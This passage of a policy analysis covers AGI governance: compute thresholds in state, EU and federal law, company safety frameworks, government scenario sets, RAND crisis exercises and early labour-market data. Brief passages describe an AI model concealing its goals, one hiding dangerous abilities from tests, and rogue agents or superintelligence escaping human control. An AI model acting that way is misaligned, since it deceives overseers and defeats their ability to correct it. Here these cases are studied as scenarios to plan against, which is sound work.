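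California's SB 53 counts a model as a "frontier model" only if its total training compute is above a set threshold. If most of the year's Claude models did not exceed it, Anthropic did not have to publish the law's transparency report for them, and an accident with one of them, however serious, would not be a critical safety incident under the law. New York and Illinois will treat similar models the same way from January.

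Anthropic almost certainly remains covered. "Most" suggests that at least one released model exceeded the threshold, and SB 53 also counts models that a company has started training but never releases. Because its revenue is far above $500 million, Anthropic is then a large frontier developer, which must publish a safety framework and protect whistleblowers. It already publishes detailed reports on its models, so the public may notice no difference for now, but it could stop publishing them for most models without breaking this part of the law.

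A competitor that kept every model below 10^26 operations would be outside all three state laws, even if it had $50 billion in revenue and the best model in the world. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that the more capable Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods are about three times as efficient. If both guesses are right, a company could now build an equally capable model with 10^26 operations and remain outside the laws, which apply only above that number.

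The EU's lower threshold still covers any of these models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. To cover a model trained with less, the Commission would have to use its power to designate. That power may soon determine who is covered, though it looked like a minor backstop when the EU adopted the law in 2024.

The disclosure also affects proposals for international agreements that would verify compliance by monitoring large clusters of chips. If a dangerous model needs less computing power than the negotiators assumed, a government or company could train it on unmonitored chips. backslashN thinks this may be possible soon or already. Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need, and that the largest models may still need a lot. Negotiators could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, but there would be many more of them to inspect.

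### Company frameworks

The leading developers use dangerous capabilities as thresholds in their safety policies. A company tests each model for specified abilities and promises stronger safeguards, or a halt, if the model reaches them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm substantially easier, and "Critical" if it could create unprecedented ones.

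The framework's thresholds for self-improvement show how specific such a definition can be. A model is rated High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. It is rated Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it cuts the time needed for a generation of progress to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. An outsider could dispute the measurements but would know what to measure, which is not true of most definitions of AGI.

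Capability thresholds work even when tests are inconclusive, as long as the policy specifies how to decide in cases of doubt. In May 2025 Anthropic put stronger protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for helping to make weapons. Its policy required no proof that the model had done so. Anthropic later used expectations in a similar way when it announced that it had met its threshold for accelerated research. This rule would work poorly in a contract, where a party should not lose money just because nobody can rule out that a threshold has been crossed.

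Companies write these thresholds, run most of the tests and can change the rules. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. SB 53 makes such changes harder to hide by requiring large frontier developers to describe the thresholds they use for catastrophic risk, follow their published frameworks and explain any material change within 30 days. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this kind of mandatory transparency as the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. But under SB 53 the developer still chooses the content of the framework that the state enforces, so it can comply by setting a high threshold and truthfully reporting that its models are below it.

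### Federal action in 2026

The US government has mostly relied on executive orders and promises. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. By June 2026 Trump had signed another order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes Trump's order as an important step forward but calls on Congress to build something permanent on it, and the revocation of Biden's order is a good argument for doing so.

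In September the White House used the simplest possible threshold, a list of names. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", promising independent audits and internal controls, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. A list makes it clear which companies are covered, without anyone having to calculate how much compute a training run used. But this commitment is only "morally binding", and it does not cover companies that didn't sign.

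Congress has moved more slowly. A June draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July both were among the backers of the FRONTIER Act, which would impose duties that vary with the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

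By early December there were three stronger proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Proposal | Who tests | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (bipartisan discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies, before internal or external use | Set safety standards, block releases, and limit the growth of capabilities or of inputs to development |
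| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | License advanced models before release |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (Representative Trahan) | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. None has become law. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, the computation needed for a given capability would fall about 15-fold in that time. Any computation threshold that Congress wrote into the bill would therefore need revising before the first developer had to comply with it.

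OpenAI's June proposal also differs from these bills in what happens when a model reaches the threshold. It would require the most capable models to be evaluated by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation before public release. The centre could recommend changes but not block the model, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. This deadline rule would stop an understaffed agency from holding up products indefinitely, but it would also provide the least protection when the agency had the most models to test. A drafter could instead allow one short extension when early results show a serious danger.

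Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, set off an argument over where to set a compute threshold. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the bill as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. It would class models above 10^25 operations as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, objected that this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He later said that leading models use roughly 10^27 operations, about a hundred times the proposed threshold, and warned that the cost of compliance would favour the richest laboratories (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

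Kaplan's disclosure, made four days after that second objection, weakens it. If most of the year's Claude models used less than 10^26, they were less than ten times above a threshold of 10^25, and a threshold near 10^27 would have missed nearly all of them. Sacks's point about start-ups is stronger, since many can afford $14 million of computing. But a legislature can exempt small companies from the expensive duties, as the three states do, without raising the threshold for everyone.

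### Compute, capability, revenue or a list of names

| Trigger | Cost of checking | How a developer might avoid it | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Low, given honest records | Train more efficiently, copy a larger model's abilities into a smaller one, or undercount | Before training begins |
| Dangerous capability | High, since it needs experts and time | Test weakly, or train a model that hides the ability | Once there is a model to test |
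| Revenue | Very low | Develop privately and sell little | Up to a year late |
| Named developers | Almost none | Decline to sign, or start a new company | At once, for those on the list |

Legislators care about capability, so it makes sense to decide which safeguards a model needs by testing its capability. But a regulator can't test a model before it exists, and can't afford to test every one. If developers release 300 sizeable models a year and a thorough test costs €1 million, testing them all would cost €300 million. If a compute threshold picked out 30 of them, testing would cost €30 million, and the developers of the other 270 could carry on without a test.

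In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute as a good first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, because a developer can calculate it before training, a regulator can check it against records, and it correlates with capability. They did not want it to determine which safeguards a model needs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group of academics at the governor's request, favoured compute over other measures of cost but preferred to combine it with further measures. Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for fixed thresholds to work well.

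The events of 2026 support Hooker on California's threshold and Heim and Koessler on the general method. A threshold works as a filter if nearly every dangerous model is above it. Catching extra models adds little burden when the only consequences are a notification and a short test. The EU's threshold still roughly works this way, but California's no longer does, because some of the models that advanced the frontier are below it and no other part of the law covers them.

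Revenue is a useful second condition for expensive duties such as audits, but a poor indicator of danger. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. Under SB 53, it could train the largest model in the world and still not count as a "large" developer until the year after it began to earn revenue. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed using a company's spending on AI research and development instead. A spending threshold would cover a rich laboratory with no customers, and would still cover a company that found better training methods. It would miss a small team that copied a dangerous model cheaply, so the regulator would still need the power to designate individual models.

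A frontier law could sensibly combine several rules. Any developer that exceeds either 10^25 operations or a set level of research spending would have to notify the regulator. The required safeguards would then depend on test results, and only large companies would pay for yearly audits. The regulator could also apply the law to any other model, based on published evidence of a dangerous ability. Each rule would cover a weakness in another, but the law would be longer and companies would have more to dispute.

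### Details that decide whether a threshold works

The event that triggers a legal duty matters as much as the numerical threshold. Under SB 53, a developer publishes its transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, but its staff may have used the model for months by then. Release is therefore too late a trigger for a law concerned with AI research automation. SB 53 does require large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The SAFE AI Act would go further and require tests before internal use.

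A contract needs a decision-maker whom neither party controls, a deadline for the decision and a date on which the rights change anyway. A government buying AI services could avoid the word AGI by tying a right to renegotiate to an independent test on the government's own tasks. The contract should also specify the budget per task and the software around the model, since the software alone greatly affected GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

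Someone also has to be able to change the threshold. The European Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold itself, through a delegated act that the European Parliament or the member states can veto. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, and the legislature has to pass them. The department's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, less than a month after Kaplan's disclosure. If legislators take a year to act on them, another sixfold gain in efficiency would cut what now takes 10^26 operations to 1.7 × 10^25.

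## Testing plans against scenarios and exercises

A department that signs a seven-year contract in 2027 cannot wait for forecasters to agree on whether AGI will arrive in 2028 or 2050, but it can check whether the contract would work in several different versions of 2030. Planners do this with scenarios, which are consistent accounts of possible futures used to test plans rather than predict the future. In an exercise, people act out a scenario and make decisions in it. Both methods work without a predicted date for AGI, but someone has to choose which futures to include.

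### How the British government built its scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is a set of five futures that the office wants every British department to use as a common baseline. It developed the method in 2023 with more than 70 experts:

1. The office chose five "critical uncertainties", factors that matter a great deal to the future of AI and are hard to predict.
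2. For each one it described two plausible extremes for 2030, which form the ends of an axis.
3. Five axes with two ends each give 2^5, or 32, combinations. The office compared every outcome with every other and dropped the combinations that were implausible or contradictory, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they thought most varied and informative.
4. The office wrote a full narrative for each of the five.

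For the 2026 edition it rewrote the evidence and the narratives. It also made the effect on jobs a sixth uncertainty, because the first edition had combined it with how widely people use AI. Each scenario now has a score from 1 to 5 on each axis:

| Uncertainty, and what a 5 means | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
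| Distribution and access: many developers compete, and anyone can afford the best systems | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security: AI acts as intended, and misuse is less severe | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption: businesses use AI throughout and give it wide autonomy | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement: AI mainly replaces workers | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation: states agree on shared standards | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

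The scores are relative to what the office considers plausible for 2030, so even a 1 on capability means AI substantially better than that of mid-2026. They are also rough. Slow Burn scores 3 for distribution in its narrative but 2 in an annex to the same document.

The scenarios follow three trajectories. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows and AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, progress continues and AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks, which meets the common definition of AGI. In Take-Off, AI automates AI research, which rapidly accelerates progress. Three of the five scenarios include AGI by 2030, but the office deliberately gives no probabilities, so the count does not imply a 60 percent chance.

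The scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score but very different results. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and unemployment is stable. In Transformation Economy, companies automate whole roles and unemployment rises to recession levels. Even if a labour ministry knew the exact date of AGI, it would not know which scenario to expect.

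Augmented Growth is a new scenario that replaced "Unpredictable Advanced AI", which the office merged with "AI on a Knife Edge" to make Take-Off. "AI Disappoints" became Slow Burn because the office now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively. "AI Wild West" became Open Frontier, and its capability score fell from 3 to 1. "AI Disrupts the Workforce" became Transformation Economy, and its adoption score rose from 3 to 5, since many companies would have to adopt AI before it could replace workers on that scale.

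The set of scenarios has gaps that a planner should fill. Every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of 4 or 5, so none covers the future that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, in which very capable AI spreads slowly. The office acknowledges that this could happen. The fastest scenario, Take-Off, may also be too slow. In it, AI surpasses experts from 2029, while the AI Futures Project thinks this could well happen before 2028. A capability score of 1 describes AI that in 2030 still cannot drive scientific breakthroughs on its own. AI may already have passed that point in mathematics with the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, five months after the scenarios came out, though the description could still hold for open-ended office work.

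### One procurement plan in five futures

The office mainly recommends using the scenarios for stress testing, in which officials take a policy through all five and look for changes that would help in several of them. Suppose a British benefits agency with 10,000 caseworkers signs a contract from 2027 to 2033. One American company will supply an AI model for a fixed yearly fee and run it on its own computers. The agency will cut 3,000 posts by 2030, and a caseworker will approve every decision the model drafts.

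| Scenario | Where the plan fails | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | The model still needs regular human help, so the agency misses the staff it cut. Market prices fall, but its fee doesn't. | Cut posts only after the model has proved itself; add a right to renegotiate the fee |
| Open Frontier | Cheap models that anyone can download do the job nearly as well. Frequent cyberattacks interrupt the service. | Add a right to switch models; keep staff who can process claims without AI |
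| Augmented Growth | The plan mostly works, but computing power is scarce, and caseworkers struggle whenever the model fails. | Reserve computing capacity; have staff practise without AI |
| Transformation Economy | Unemployment brings a surge in claims. Two American companies hold nearly the whole market, so the agency has little bargaining power at renewal. | Limit what extra claims can cost; keep reserve staff |
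| Take-Off | The US government controls access to the best systems. The leading model conceals its goals, and caseworkers approve decisions they barely understand. | Check a sample of cases independently; be able to switch the model off |

Keeping some caseworkers who can handle urgent claims without AI would help in all five scenarios. These caseworkers would make up for a weak model in Slow Burn, cover interruptions in Open Frontier and Augmented Growth, and help with the extra claims in Transformation Economy. In Take-Off, the agency could not safely switch off the model without them. A right to switch suppliers would help in fewer scenarios. It would save money in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, but in Transformation Economy there would be almost no other suppliers to switch to.

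Paying for each claim the model completes would better protect the agency in Slow Burn, where the model does less than expected, but would cost far more in Transformation Economy. A price per claim with a yearly cap would limit the damage in both.

Human approval, which appears to be the plan's main safeguard, fails in Take-Off, the most dangerous scenario, because people there almost always accept the AI's recommendation. The agency could instead have caseworkers decide a random sample of claims without seeing the model's answers, then compare their decisions with the model's. This would also reveal ordinary errors in the other four scenarios.

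A stress test does not show whether a change is worth its cost. If the agency kept 500 reserve caseworkers at £50,000 each, it would spend £25 million a year, a sixth of the £150 million it hoped to save by cutting 3,000 posts. If a long interruption would cost £500 million more without the reserve, the reserve would be worth keeping as long as the chance of such an interruption was above 5 percent a year. The scenarios help the agency notice that possible loss, but someone still has to estimate how likely it is. Counting the scenarios in which a change helps cannot replace that estimate, because it treats all five scenarios as equally likely.

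The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the set for health. It assumed high AI capability and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, which it tested in interviews with clinicians, regulators, academics and others. That choice makes sense for deciding whether Britain should build or buy medical AI. But it leaves out both futures in which progress slows, so a plan that depended on AI working well would pass too easily. The benefits agency's staff cuts, for example, do the most obvious harm in Slow Burn.

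The Government Office for Science also recommends backcasting, which means choosing a preferred future and working back to the steps that would lead there. It recommends testing plans against sudden shocks as well. In one of its examples, safety checks agreed between governments and developers fail because nobody can test a general system in every use.

### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

A written stress test cannot show whether senior officials would agree on what to do in a crisis. RAND has studied this with an exercise format called "The Day After". RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes earlier uses of the format, for nuclear proliferation and then for attacks on information systems. In the AGI version, 10 to 16 people spend two hours on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They usually play the heads of US departments who advise the president on national security,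 and they need no preparation. An expert briefs them and they debate what to recommend. Then the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they have to decide again. Note-takers record what the players disagreed about and what they wished the government already had.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercise runs that began in spring 2025. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control caused the attack and are spreading around the world.

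In the first half, the players found that their best responses were incompatible. If China had attacked, they wanted to mobilise forces around Taiwan. If the agents were acting alone, they wanted China to quickly help shut down networks. So they looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, all of which a government could start on now.

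The players also wanted better ways to trace an attack to its source. This finding is weaker evidence, because RAND wrote the scenario so that nobody knew the source. In the second half, the players received confirmation that rogue agents were responsible. That may have made their task unrealistically easy, since a real government might have to act without ever being sure.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on another scenario, which RAND ran six times. Players responded to intelligence that China would spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had passed a performance threshold it called AGI, and asked for government support. The most relevant finding for AGI planning is that players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended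 on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

The definitions may not have caused the recommendations. Someone who already favours confronting China may find a definition in which AGI gives a decisive advantage more convincing. RAND could test this by randomly assigning groups different definitions before the same crisis. It has enough games to do so. Rich Girven, of RAND, reported 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, totalling more than 1,400 hours of play. Even before such a test, a government can avoid part of the problem by agreeing in advance what evidence it would need to accept a company's claim to have achieved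 AGI.

The players were not representative of the people who would make these decisions. Of the 50 players in the four Robot Insurgency runs, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One run had a single person with government experience and nine junior analysts. A later series may have come closer to the real mix of expertise. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises on the accidental release of an AI-designed virus, with 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists.

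### The Canadian workshop

Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a one-day workshop in Ottawa on March 26, 2025. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota explain that the workshop's scenarios combined three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, whether people can control it, and how many developers compete at the frontier.

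- **AI Stall.** AI hardly improves but becomes easier to control, and the main danger is misuse.
- **Precarious Precipice.** AI falls short of AGI but transforms the economy, and people gradually hand over their decisions to it.
- **Hypercompetition.** Two or more actors control superintelligent systems, which could lead to an extremely fast war.
- **Hyperpower.** One actor controls the only superintelligence and could become a global tyrant.
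- **Rogue ASI.** Nobody can control an artificial superintelligence, and humanity's survival is at risk.

The British scenarios focus more on jobs and public services, while the Canadian ones focus on who holds power, so they are useful to different ministries. A finance ministry would learn little from Hyperpower, but a foreign ministry could use it to ask what Canada would offer a country that controlled the only superintelligence.

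The workshop's main finding was that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. This is unsurprising because the organisers chose the scenarios to highlight neglected risks, and three of the five involve superintelligence. The stakes and the uncertainty still justify the conclusion, but the workshop adds little evidence about how likely those futures are.

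Some of its recommendations are also in tension. Participants wanted governments to promote the adoption of reliable AI but limit it where people might lose control of important decisions. They also wanted no one to develop AGI until a legitimate process had judged the risk tolerable. A country like Canada cannot ensure that alone, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that governments outside the leading AI powers prepare agreements that the leading powers could join later. Canadian diplomats could start this work even if Washington and Beijing are not yet interested.

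### Europe's dependence on foreign AI

In the procurement example, a right to switch suppliers was little use once two American companies controlled the market. Negele and colleagues, from RAND and the Centre for Future Generations, see a similar danger for Europe as a whole. They estimate that Europe hosts about 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with roughly 75 percent in the United States. EU start-ups attract 6 percent of global venture funding for AI, and European models lag six to 12 months behind American and Chinese ones. If these trends continue, Negele and colleagues expect the EU to face a choice between deep dependence on foreign AI and economic and strategic decline.

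Europe has some leverage because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But threatening to withhold these machines would be risky, because Europe depends on the United States for security guarantees and digital infrastructure.

The study by Negele and colleagues reviews about 300 publications and does not test a European plan against scenarios, but the five British scenarios show why such a test would matter. In Open Frontier, many countries compete and good models are cheap, so Europe's dependence on America shrinks even if the EU spends little. In Take-Off, a lag of six months could be serious, and the US government decides which allies get access. A large investment in European data centres could therefore be essential in one future and wasteful in another. Negele and colleagues leave such choices to the AGI Preparedness Report that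 they want the European Commission to request. That report could start by identifying which investments would still be useful if progress slowed. One would be staff who can evaluate foreign models, since Europe will have to decide which models to trust in all five scenarios.

### The US defence committee

The US defence department has a legal duty to plan for AGI. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) requires the department's Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to report by January 31, 2027, with a public version. The committee must also assess what adversaries are doing and how commanders could override advanced AI. Because it has to look ahead over several time horizons, it could use scenarios instead of relying on one forecast.

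The committee may not have the resources to do this well. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that it has no dedicated staff or budget and might meet only three or four times before the report is due. Its members include the deputy secretary of defence and the second-highest officers of the armed services, who have little time and may delegate the work. As of June 30, there was no public sign that the committee existed, though the law did not require an announcement. Senator Jim Banks asked for a briefing in March, and such pressure from Congress may be the best way to prevent a report that merely meets the deadline.

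The department has struggled to staff related work. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing the department's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February. In June, an amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the department's chief AI officer.

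Federal agencies now use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. The Pentagon accordingly renamed its chief AI office the Super Intelligence Office in November but kept its mission the same, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). If the term covers every AI product the department buys, it cannot distinguish between the Slow Burn and Take-Off scenarios. The committee will need to say which abilities it is planning for.

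### China's Five-Year Plan

In March 2026, China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. One sentence encourages innovation in AI agents, robots and related technologies, and calls on the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* describes this as the first explicit mention of AGI in a major national policy document. Trivium interprets the word "explore" as a sign that Beijing doubts whether building larger versions of current models is the only route to AGI.

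The translation is disputed. In an online discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, one commenter notes that the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, has appeared in the country's AI plans since 2017 and may be better translated as "general-purpose AI". But "explore development paths" is a slightly odd phrase for general-purpose AI, which already existed in 2026, so "AGI" seems a somewhat more natural translation. With either translation, half a sentence in a 140-page document is weak evidence of a national race to AGI.

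The plan gives much more attention to using AI. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that the plan puts broad deployment across the economy ahead of an exclusive focus on the frontier. The chapter order in EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, is consistent with this, since upgrading traditional industries comes before developing new ones. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the plan also promises "extraordinary measures" to support AI and other advanced technologies. Janes reports that the plan gives priority to AI and autonomous systems in the armed forces.

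A strategy of wide deployment would serve China well in Slow Burn or Open Frontier, where practical use matters more than having the best model, but less well in Take-Off, where a small lead at the frontier could decide a conflict. American planners who prepare only for a Chinese sprint to AGI, as in RAND's Two Moonshots, could miss the competition over deployment that China's published plan describes. But that plan would probably not reveal a secret AGI programme, so planners have reason to prepare for both.

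### Whether any of this changes plans

Scenarios cannot show that a future is likely, and playing through a crisis does not prove that a policy would work. Players in RAND's games recommend an action but do not find out whether China would have cooperated or the networks would have shut down. The results also depend on the designers, who decide what the players know and how the crisis develops. When several groups make the same mistake or ask for the same missing tool, that is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show how often the problem would occur or how much a government should spend on it.

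There is little evidence that these methods improve decisions. The Government Office for Science says that departments have used its first set of scenarios to test policies and that demand is regular, but it does not name a policy that changed. The health department's example describes how officials adapted the scenarios but does not report any decision. The RAND and Canadian publications list what participants thought governments should do. No public case has been found of a government changing a plan for AGI because of one of these scenarios or exercises.

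Such changes may have happened in private, and officials rarely credit a workshop when they rewrite a policy. The exercises may also have helped in ways that are hard to trace, for instance by introducing people who will have to work together in a crisis. But a department could easily collect better evidence. Before an exercise, it could write down its current plan, budget and expected decision. Afterwards it could record what it would change, who would be responsible and by when, and check six months later whether it had made the changes. If several exercises in a row changed nothing, the department could reasonably spend the time on something else.

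## Planning for jobs, tax and financial stability

In the British government's Transformation Economy scenario, companies hand so many roles to AI that unemployment reaches recession levels by 2030. Employment data for 2026 show nothing on that scale, but employers are hiring fewer young people for some of the work AI can do. Economists disagree about how much of that fall AI has caused. Labour ministries have to decide on this evidence how far to prepare for much larger job losses. Finance ministries could err by relying on wage taxes that AI may erode, or by spending in anticipation of AI profits that may never come.

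### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses American payroll records. It followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at companies that used the payroll firm ADP throughout January 2021 to June 2026, and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or assist. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups therefore fell by 19% relative to the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81), which is the study's headline figure. A year earlier, the relative decline was 15%.

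Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Since 22- to 25-year-olds make up less than a tenth of the sample, a sharp change in their employment hardly affects the total.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. The rate at which young workers left or lost those jobs fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed occupations, so a ministry that watched only redundancy notices would have missed the change. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to hand over a task, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work.

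None of this proves that AI caused the gap. Without adjustments, young people's employment fell 18 percentage points more in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the difference to nine points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to eight, with a 95% interval from a 19-point loss to a three-point gain. These adjustments may remove some of AI's own effect, because language models are good at the written, formal knowledge that degrees teach. The market for young graduates may also have weakened for other reasons.

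Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of the study, called its diagnosis flawed. Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, which makes the later gap harder to attribute to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that by November 2022 employment in the exposed occupations, relative to the rest, had returned to roughly its pre-pandemic level, and that it has since fallen below it. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. AI is therefore a plausible cause of part of the gap, but the study cannot show how large a part. National surveys also show a smaller gap than the ADP records do.

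The French results are similar. In an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. This does not mean that 75,000 jobs are lost each year, because permanent contracts also ended less often. Companies that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment.

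Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) links a 28% fall in junior hiring for office jobs to remote work, arguing that jobs people can do from home are easier to automate. The American data give this only limited support, since accounting for remote work alone reduces the difference from 18 points to 15.

Canada's results are harder to attribute to AI. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). A general slump in hiring hurts young people most because they are the ones looking for a first job. A labour ministry can allow for this by comparing first-time hires in exposed and unexposed occupations, rather than watching youth unemployment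 alone.

### Programmers' output

Programmers adopted AI early, so their work should show its effect on productivity sooner than most. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that were later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that the extra changes were not mostly broken, but weaker evidence that the company got twice as much useful software, because a developer with a target to meet can split one change into two.

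Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

The likely reason is a bottleneck like the one in AI research. Someone still has to decide what users need, review the changes, test them together and answer for any failure. A 180% increase means 2.8 times as much code. Suppose releases depend on both code and this other work, with a weight of one quarter on code and three quarters on the rest. If only the code increases, releases rise by a factor of 2.8^0.25, or about 1.3. This is only an illustration, because the weight of one quarter was chosen to fit the result. Some of the extra code may also have gone into experiments that nobody meant to release.

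Few French companies had seen a benefit by early 2026 either. In a Banque de France survey conducted between February and April, 67% of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI (Genre and Parpais, 2026). Of those users, 31% had already noticed productivity gains, or about one firm in five overall. 38% of firms named a lack of uses for it as their main obstacle.

### Why these data are a weak guide to AGI

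All these studies measure partial automation, in which AI does some of a job and a person does the rest. DG Trésor, the French finance ministry's economics department, says AI can replace workers but can also make them more productive and so increase demand for their work. It concludes that studies cannot yet show the total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and companies' use of AI is still modest.

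More time would not entirely solve the problem, because as AI takes on more of a job, demand has to grow faster to make up for the labour saved. Suppose AI does a share *a* of an accountant's work at almost no cost. The accountant can then serve 1 / (1 − *a*) times as many clients. At 60%, that is 2.5 times as many, and if lower prices attract 2.5 times as much business, no accountant loses a job. At 90%, business would have to grow tenfold. At 100%, no increase in demand would save the jobs. Employment could therefore hold steady for years and then fall quickly with little warning.

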